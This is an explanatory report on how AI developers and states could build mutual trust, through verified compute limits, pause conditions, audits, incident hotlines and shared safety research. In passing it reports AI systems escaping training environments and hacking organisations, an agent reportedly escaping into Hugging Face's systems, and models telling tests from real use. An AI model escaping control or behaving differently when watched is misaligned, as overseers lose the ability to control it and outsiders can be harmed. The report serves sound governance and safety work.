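# Establishing mutual trust between AI developers and states: proposals, preconditions and obstacles

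## Who has to trust whom, and about what

Mutual trust between AI developers and states is a problem in AI governance because advanced AI could cause harm across borders, while each government and company decides separately whether to take more care. Suppose state A is considering slowing its work on the most powerful AI until researchers know better how to control it. A will do so only if it knows that state B has slowed too. If B continues in secret, A loses its position relative to a rival and the danger remains.

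*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a case of this kind, an AI system that, if its makers are careless, would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction or would escape human control and do damage worldwide. A state that takes precautions alone weakens its own industry and still faces these hazards from other countries' systems. The argument applies to restraint that puts whoever adopts it at a disadvantage and works only if others join in. It doesn't apply to a precaution such as stopping thieves from copying a model, which benefits a company whatever its rivals do.

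### States and companies

The discussion so far has treated B as a single actor. In practice, companies build most frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), and B's government would have to hold those companies to whatever it had promised abroad. A therefore has to assess both B's government and how much control that government has over its own industry.

Rivalry is the obstacle to trust between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building safeguards into AI chips, describes major powers that will not regulate heavily until they have good reason to think their competitors will. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a country may refuse to bind its own companies by law unless it can see its rivals doing the same. Baker and colleagues saw signs of this reluctance in both Washington and Beijing. Senior US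 legislators opposed prominent AI safety proposals, sometimes arguing that strict rules would cede ground to China. The Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

A government faces a different difficulty with its own developers, because most of what it knows about their work comes from them. Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading companies fell short of promised spending on safety, suppressed whistleblowers or rushed out products. In August 2026 the US congressman Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory rules, saying in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. Companies have to trust governments too. A developer that lets inspectors in relies on the state not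 to leak what they find or use the access for another purpose.

Developers also watch one another. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that American AI developers increasingly thought progress might soon call for a slowdown, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, though both would gain if both cooperated.) Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly argues in *When AI builds itself* that one laboratory could pause at once, but that this would mainly change who was in front. Even modest safety measures face this problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent experts to inspect AI companies, and they warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear the cost while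 the public stays exposed to the weakest.

### Intentions, competence, process and product

One party seldom trusts another about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as usually having three parts, A trusts B to do X, and says it requires A to rely on B being both willing and able to do X. In the case of AI, B can easily be one without the other. A government may sign up to a limit in good faith but lack the means to see what goes on in its own country's data centres, and a company may sincerely want a safe model but not know how to build one.

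It is hard to know how a model will behave, because engineers don't write its behaviour line by line. They try to align the model, meaning to make its aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and then test whether they have succeeded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It has also become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

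Besides B's intentions and competence, A may care about how B builds its systems (what goes into them, who can stop a release, how well B guards them against theft) and how the finished system behaves. Good results on one of these are limited evidence about the others. A model can pass every test while its maker runs a more dangerous one in-house. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. A careful and honest developer can also produce a system that misbehaves. A could therefore be quite sure of B's good faith and still have reason to fear B's AI, and better relations between the two governments would not remove that fear.

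### Trust, assurance and verification

Trust here means a willingness to rely on another party's conduct without being able to check or compel it fully. If A could see everything B did and stop whatever A disliked, A would not need to trust B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that past a certain point, the more one monitors someone, the less one trusts them. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a mathematical study of users and AI developers, applies this idea by treating trust as reduced monitoring where monitoring takes resources. Some of its simulated users check a developer every time, while others adjust their checks based on what they have seen so far.

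The philosopher Annette Baier drew a further distinction between trust and mere reliance. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed but not betrayed, because only a person can betray someone. On that view, A's reliance on a finished AI system is closer to reliance on the clock, and A trusts, in the full sense, the people who made the system.

Verification is checking, by agreed means, whether a party keeps a stated rule. A panel of government experts convened by the United Nations (2007) described it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Verifying that a party keeps a rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. If B promises to train no model with more than a certain amount of computation, inspectors might confirm that B kept the promise, but the models below the limit might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat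 choosing rules that achieve their purpose as a separate and unsolved problem.

Checking an AI system is much harder for an outsider than for the developer that controls it. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, contrasts a developer, which has full control of its system and can query it at will, with an outsider, which faces all the same technical problems and must also work from whatever signals the other side chooses to send.

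Assurance is evidence that gives one party grounds for confidence in another's conduct or system. It can come from verification, test results, documents or interviews with staff. Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of AI companies. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, by their loose estimate. Auditors at this level largely accept the company's own statements, so they can catch mistakes but would probably miss a deliberate lie. At the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect buildings without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. In January 2026 nobody could do this, but Brundage and colleagues thought it possible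 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Even then, an entirely new trick could defeat the audit, so every level still requires some trust.

Sources differ on whether verification replaces trust or builds it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, writes "The more trust, the less need for verification", which suggests that the two are substitutes. The Secretary-General's foreword to the 2007 United Nations report describes effective verification as a way to build trust among states. These views are compatible if trust can develop over time. A inspects B today because it doesn't trust B, and after ten years of clean inspections it may have reason to.

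### How developers make a model, and what outsiders can see

Trust between AI developers and states depends heavily on what there is to check. A modern AI model is essentially an enormous set of learned numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. To find those numbers, a developer needs compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models) and data, typically an immense number of examples from across the internet, which its staff collect, clean and filter.

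The next step is training, which builds or changes a model. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specifications. They combine it with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and deploy it to customers or only to their own staff. Running a finished model, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot, is called inference.

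The chips and the buildings that house them are the easiest part to observe, because frontier training happens on an industrial scale. Baker and colleagues caution that a state could hide or disperse its data centres, and that finding one falls well short of knowing what it is used for. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Observers can also infer less from a building's size than they once could, because developers now get much of their improvement from later rounds of training and from letting models work longer on each question. Developers can also train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation.

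Data, training methods and weights are mostly trade secrets. The exception is open-weight models, because anyone may download their weights and nobody can recall them afterwards. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), developers generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access, meaning that evaluators can question the model and read its answers but cannot examine its weights or training data.

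Anyone can test a public product, which is useful, but Baker and colleagues give reasons not to rely on it. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make the model behave better for them than for other users. A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal its history, such as whether it lacks a safeguard because the safeguard failed or because someone trained it away. And testing a public product provides no information about systems that the public cannot use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside knowledge is especially limited for models that a company uses only internally.

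### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Those internal systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is an imperfect measure, but Claude had also begun to run experiments. In a project published in April 2026, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in a safety research problem, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had recovered in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If this trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, and people might lose the ability to follow or stop the process. Anthropic said it expected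 to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Four answers

Supporters of verified limits want states to agree on rules and set up ways to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this can work even between countries that deeply distrust each other. Advocates of gradual trust-building would start with smaller steps, such as hotlines and the kind of safety research that, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), rivals could share out of self-interest. Others would have a coalition of willing states agree on common rules first, then use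 their combined influence to bring in the rest. Sceptics of all such agreements would rely on each state's own interest in keeping control of its AI, or on the threat of retaliation against a rival that goes too far.

These camps differ partly over what kind of problem they face. If nobody yet knows how to build a safe system, B's sincerity does little to protect A, and engineering may matter more than diplomacy. Verifying limits also requires a way to check a rival's computing without exposing its secrets. Harack thinks existing methods, which run an agreed test on private data and reveal only the result, are probably adequate for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against a determined great power. It is unclear whether nuclear and chemical arms control is an encouraging precedent. Anthropic notes that such regimes took decades to build and doubts that AI will allow as much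 time. It is also unsettled whether competition rules out restraint or only makes each side's restraint depend on the other's. An agreement between states is of little use unless governments and the companies under them can rely on each other.

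## Proposals to replace trust with verified limits

Supporters of verified limits argue that rivals can make a deal without trusting each other if each can check that the other is keeping it. A party that can see its rival staying within an agreed limit doesn't have to judge the rival's character or guess its plans, and it can resume its own work if the rival breaks the limit. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites decades of nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow as evidence that this can work, as long as the designers of a deal assume that the parties don't trust each other at all.

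When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might continue. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the term "assurance dilemma" for this problem, in which neither side knows whether the other will keep its word. Going by Vance's answer, good evidence that China had paused would remove at least part of his reason for hesitating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which the two countries could sign without becoming any less suspicious of each other.

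The checks would not have to be perfect. One side needs to learn of a serious violation early enough to respond, and the other needs to expect that it will. If a small secret project couldn't change who was ahead, inspectors could miss one without much harm. Whether a small AI project could change that depends on how fast the technology is moving and how cheaply a developer can advance it.

### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

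On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, the company's policy research arm. The essay describes three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off. In the second, which Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to, AI does most of the work of building AI while people still choose the direction. In the third, recursive self-improvement begins, and the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and public institutions can catch up, but they don't ask anyone to stop now.

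Anthropic sets strict conditions for a slowdown or pause. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, and the arrangement would have to prevent anyone from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic writes that if systems for all this existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

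That sentence is a prediction about Anthropic's own conduct, and it commits the company to very little. It specifies no date or capability level, and it leaves Anthropic to judge whether the verification is good enough. A single hold-out near the frontier would also release the company from it.

Favaro and Clark distinguish detecting an AI project from verifying what it is doing, and they think that even detection, the easier task, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easy to conceal, and the temptation to cheat is enormous because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to show that verifying a complex technology is possible in principle. They do not propose a design for verifying AI, but they promise research and meetings with policymakers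 and other companies.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Seven weeks later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking their government to help create what the essay said was missing. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support work between countries on the technical methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. Pacing here means slowing development, or pausing it for a time, by agreement, and the signatories don't ask anyone to start doing so.

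The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list late that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies. By early August Willison gave the total as 1,324. Some signatories work in recruitment or sales, but many are very senior. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which signatories make up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz also notes that no one from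 SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, is on the list.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios.

The statement contains no mechanism, threshold or timetable. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says the statement's drafters left the means of pacing undefined, and the signatories would probably not agree on them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* infers from the personal comments on the statement's website that signing it does not imply agreement. One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon urgently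 want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another, who signs as viemccoy, opposes stopping altogether. IFP, an American think tank, divides the text into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to pace it is a good remedy. Someone could agree that automation would be dangerous and still doubt the remedy, and the statement is too short to do much to persuade them.

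Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the wording as too soft and called "pace" a weasel word. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz shares most of Soares's fears but defends the wording. He argues that many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop", and that people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to prepare. This is a good argument about how to get more signatures, but it also means that the 1,300 signatures are evidence of support for preparing, not for any particular limit.

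### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's own researchers had already provided the kind of detail that the statement omits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. Everyone could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

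The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, but both countries could also gather information independently so that neither had to rely on that body's findings. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join eventually. By their rough estimates, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and the next competitor might need a couple of years if the two countries paused together but did nothing about third countries.

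The limits on training use a measure called FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform.

| Computation used to train a model | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low enough that the draft would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to revise it.

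To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods gives two reasons for tracking chips more closely than buildings: many data centres train no AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to secure because few companies can make the chips.

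Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so 16 would need roughly two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a small unmonitored cluster could still do training that the draft requires its owner to declare. At monitored sites, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training models or only running them. They would begin with continuous physical access, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of the work.

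Counting chips isn't enough, because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the level the draft leaves unmonitored. A single discovery can bring a larger drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

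The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable or undermine the verification, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They think this one is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a few people may be able to start work on a better algorithm without the thousands of expensive chips and the large amount of electricity that a large training run needs.

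The coalition would respond to violations in stages. It would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, then use diplomacy and economic sanctions against anyone working towards superintelligence. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements, but do not say how far a government might go.

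The halt has no fixed end. Conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set themselves, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement has drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse on this last point because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also concede that no government yet wants such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency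 and confidence-building measures.

The 2025 draft focuses on training, which Scher and colleagues warn will work only if the halt comes before anyone has built a model that can substantially automate AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control how developers run their existing models, which is more intrusive. The Claude agents' safety research project of April 2026 suggests that developers have since moved closer to that point, so an agreement negotiated now might need rules for inference that the draft does not contain.

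### Turning a goal into a claim that someone can check

The parties must state any rule as a claim that inspectors can find true or false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. The Safe AI Forum published this joint paper by US-based, Chinese and other researchers on 24 November 2026.

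No instrument directly measures whether a state is building an AI system that people can't control. Parties that want to prevent this might instead agree to ban very large training runs, and then test claims about a particular place and period, such as that the chips in one building did only inference last month. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by amodo from a team that builds verification tools, gives further examples. A developer might claim that certain chips are running a model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. The claim about tested models would matter most in a laboratory that uses AI to do its research, because inspectors who checked only for forbidden training might find none and miss the danger.

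The team at amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims have priority, because some of its tools can test several rules while others work for only one. Engineers can build the general-purpose tools without knowing what governments will agree to, but they can't finish the specialised ones, so the vagueness of "Pacing the Frontier" delays that work.

Shih and colleagues discuss three ways to test a claim, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses roughly comparable categories. Institutions can audit developers, usually starting from the developers' own reports. Software can produce records that are difficult to falsify, possibly using cryptography, and hardware can attest to what a developer's machines have done. The brief adds legal protection for whistleblowers, so that employees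 can credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

Shih and colleagues describe their three approaches as complementary, and a state has good reason to want more than one. Staff can mislead an auditor, and even a log that nobody can falsify covers only the computing recorded in it, so it can't help inspectors find a data centre they don't know about.

They also don't claim that the tools are ready. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of officials and companies. They discuss how to conduct verification research that both sides trust, which qualifies the idea that checking makes trust unnecessary. If American engineers build a monitoring device for a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials will want to know that it doesn't spy on them, and the Americans will want to know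 that nobody has tampered with it. Each government would still rely on the equipment and the people who made it, but that is probably easier than relying on a rival's intentions, because both sides can take the equipment apart.

### Who would gain, and who would enforce the limits

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's essay concerned the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before publishing the essay, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. It reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, believed Anthropic wanted government intervention to protect its position against cheaper open-source rivals. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether the company hoped to preserve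 the current competitive order or to slow its competitors while it regrouped.

The June releases were consistent with Anthropic's essay, since nobody had met its conditions. Fudan University's critique finds them inconsistent because it treats the essay as a call to halt research. But an offer that requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody else invents a verification system is weak evidence of willingness to stop. The July statement is better evidence that the concern is more than one company's marketing. Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing", yet OpenAI endorsed the statement and hundreds of its employees signed it, although a freeze that locked in Anthropic's advantage would have harmed them.

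A limit on training could favor incumbents even if everyone's motives are good. Under a limit like MIRI's, companies could keep selling the large models they had already trained, while a newcomer could not train one to compete with them. Scher and colleagues would apply the same limit on new training to leading developers as to everyone else, but they don't explain how to share the benefits of the old models.

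A more serious danger, which Anthropic itself raises, is that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. Anthropic therefore proposes to slow down only if everyone else near the frontier does too. Fudan University's critique questions whether this covers enough people, given the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source projects working on AI. Scher and colleagues would reply that most of these groups lack the chips to train a frontier model. That argument is strong for now, but it weakens each year as algorithms improve and training needs fewer chips, which is why their scheme depends so heavily on the research ban.

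Enforcement is a different problem, because detecting a violation doesn't stop it. Export controls and sanctions might work on a small country. If the violator were the United States or China, the other half of the Executive Council could do little except apply pressure and resume its own development. The threat of a resumed race might be enough to make both comply, but only if each learned of the other's breach in time.

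Governments would also have to enforce the rules at home. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It suggests a partial solution based on China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside two national agencies that sit within Party-led ministries. American military secrecy could be just as serious an obstacle. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified military networks, and Fudan University's critique predicts that such arrangements will make oversight harder. An agreement would have to either exempt those systems, which would create an obvious place to hide violations, or include a way to check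 them without exposing military secrets.

The same critique notes that developers now update their models within weeks or months, so the technology could pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. Supporters of "Pacing the Frontier" instead see that speed as a reason to build the tools before anyone needs them. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit that dialogue to a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation or anything resembling an arms control deal.

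## Proposals to build trust through dialogue and joint safety work

Before inspectors can check compliance with a rule, the two sides have to agree on what it means. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hackers with the intent of helping their own companies. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Agreements on AI could run into similar trouble. When President Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should be safe for users or that Chinese technology should be protected from foreign threats.

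Checks on agreed limits also do little to help governments interpret an accident. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down hospital computers in China. Even if inspectors had confirmed a month earlier that the laboratory was obeying every rule, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments in such a case might retaliate for what was only a technical failure. Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University, mentions a milder case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open-source model helped contain it.

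Officials may also not know whom to contact. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments have the power to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists US agencies that could contribute to talks, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly in charge of the diplomacy. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety testing will tend to assume the worst, as Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, and this gives them a reason to race.

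### How an AI incident hotline would work

A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to form an incident channel. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), published after that agreement, describes confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding. They leave each side free to develop AI as fast as it likes and include no means of enforcement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which relies on agreed limits.

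In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describe how such a channel might operate. They would reserve urgent notifications for sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and a rapid, large-scale response is needed. The cause could be a malfunction, misuse, a security breach or unexpected behaviour. A model that slowly gets worse wouldn't qualify, nor would a clearly hostile act that one government attributes to the other.

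In the hospital example, the US State Department would make the call, since it already hosts the American end of a similar channel for nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests leading American models before release, would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would answer, and specialists from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, would interpret the message. The Americans would pass on technical facts about the incident, ideally using a template both sides had agreed on beforehand. The two sides would not use the call to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

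China would not be obliged to do anything in return. Its engineers might disconnect the affected networks while the American laboratory tried to stop the agent. A proposal in Lawfare describes a different use, in which China learns that a third country's AI is acquiring resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States might then have only minutes to work together.

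In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing institution built around the hotline. Officials would use it to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents after they happen. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry, and the two governments would set up the institution in phases. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

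The record of US-China hotlines is poor. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls went unanswered after the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary tried a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. That line also requires 48 hours' notice, which makes it nearly useless for a fast-moving AI incident. Elmgren and Koh would put the new channel in civilian agencies, which they expect to be less sensitive to political shocks, and keep it in use between emergencies.

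These are sensible repairs, but it's hard to say how much they would achieve. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a review of hotlines and catastrophic risk, found little empirical evidence about whether hotlines work. A caller could also lie and pass off an attack as an accident. The other side could compare the message with what its own engineers were seeing, and a government caught lying would struggle to be believed next time, but a false message might still deceive the other side for the first few hours. A government also can't report an incident that a company has hidden from it. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries have underdeveloped domestic systems for reporting incidents. They would start on the channel anyway because it costs little and takes time to build.

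### Which safety research rivals could share

Joint research exposes each side to more risk than a telephone call. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) find that how much more depends on the subject. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

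Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Some safety techniques also make models more capable. One is rewarding a model for the answers that people prefer.
- **Helping the rival more.** A leading country might give away knowledge or resources that let the other catch up.
- **Exposing other secrets.** A joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure might require details of that infrastructure.
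- **Giving a partner the chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a back door in shared software or misuse shared resources.

They then consider how these risks apply to four areas of research.

| Area | What makes it safer to share | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about AI systems and chips | It mostly confirms what the owner has already declared | Inspectors might learn about hardware and its weaknesses, or a partner might build in a way to fake compliance |
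| Protocols: agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents | They record what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a rival's systems | States and companies might bend the standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Each side can see more of what the other does on a shared system | The same tools can help build more capable or harmful AI, and a partner might tamper with them |
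| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Testing measures a model without directly improving it | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance can help a rival, and tests of hacking skill may reveal secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. A method of proving how much computation a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone train a better model. The parties can also restrict what a check reveals, as the Open Skies Treaty did by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. To stop a partner from hiding a flaw in a verification tool, engineers could develop it in the open and pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

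Cooperation here would also help governments trust the equipment used to monitor verified limits, a problem that Shih and colleagues raised. Each government is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to design. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together on methods of checking nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Dialogue can therefore support verification, and some cooperation may have to come before the checks.

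Bucknall and colleagues don't want rivals to avoid the harder areas entirely. General-purpose testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, and tests for false or biased content reveal little. Their ratings are reasoned judgements, though, and they deliberately leave the benefits of each area for others to study. Some protocols may be safe to share because they contain little that either side needs.

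### AI safety in parallel

In a July 2026 essay, Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two would exchange enough information to help each other do this work better and to see roughly what the other was doing. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now and would treat any that emerged as a bonus.

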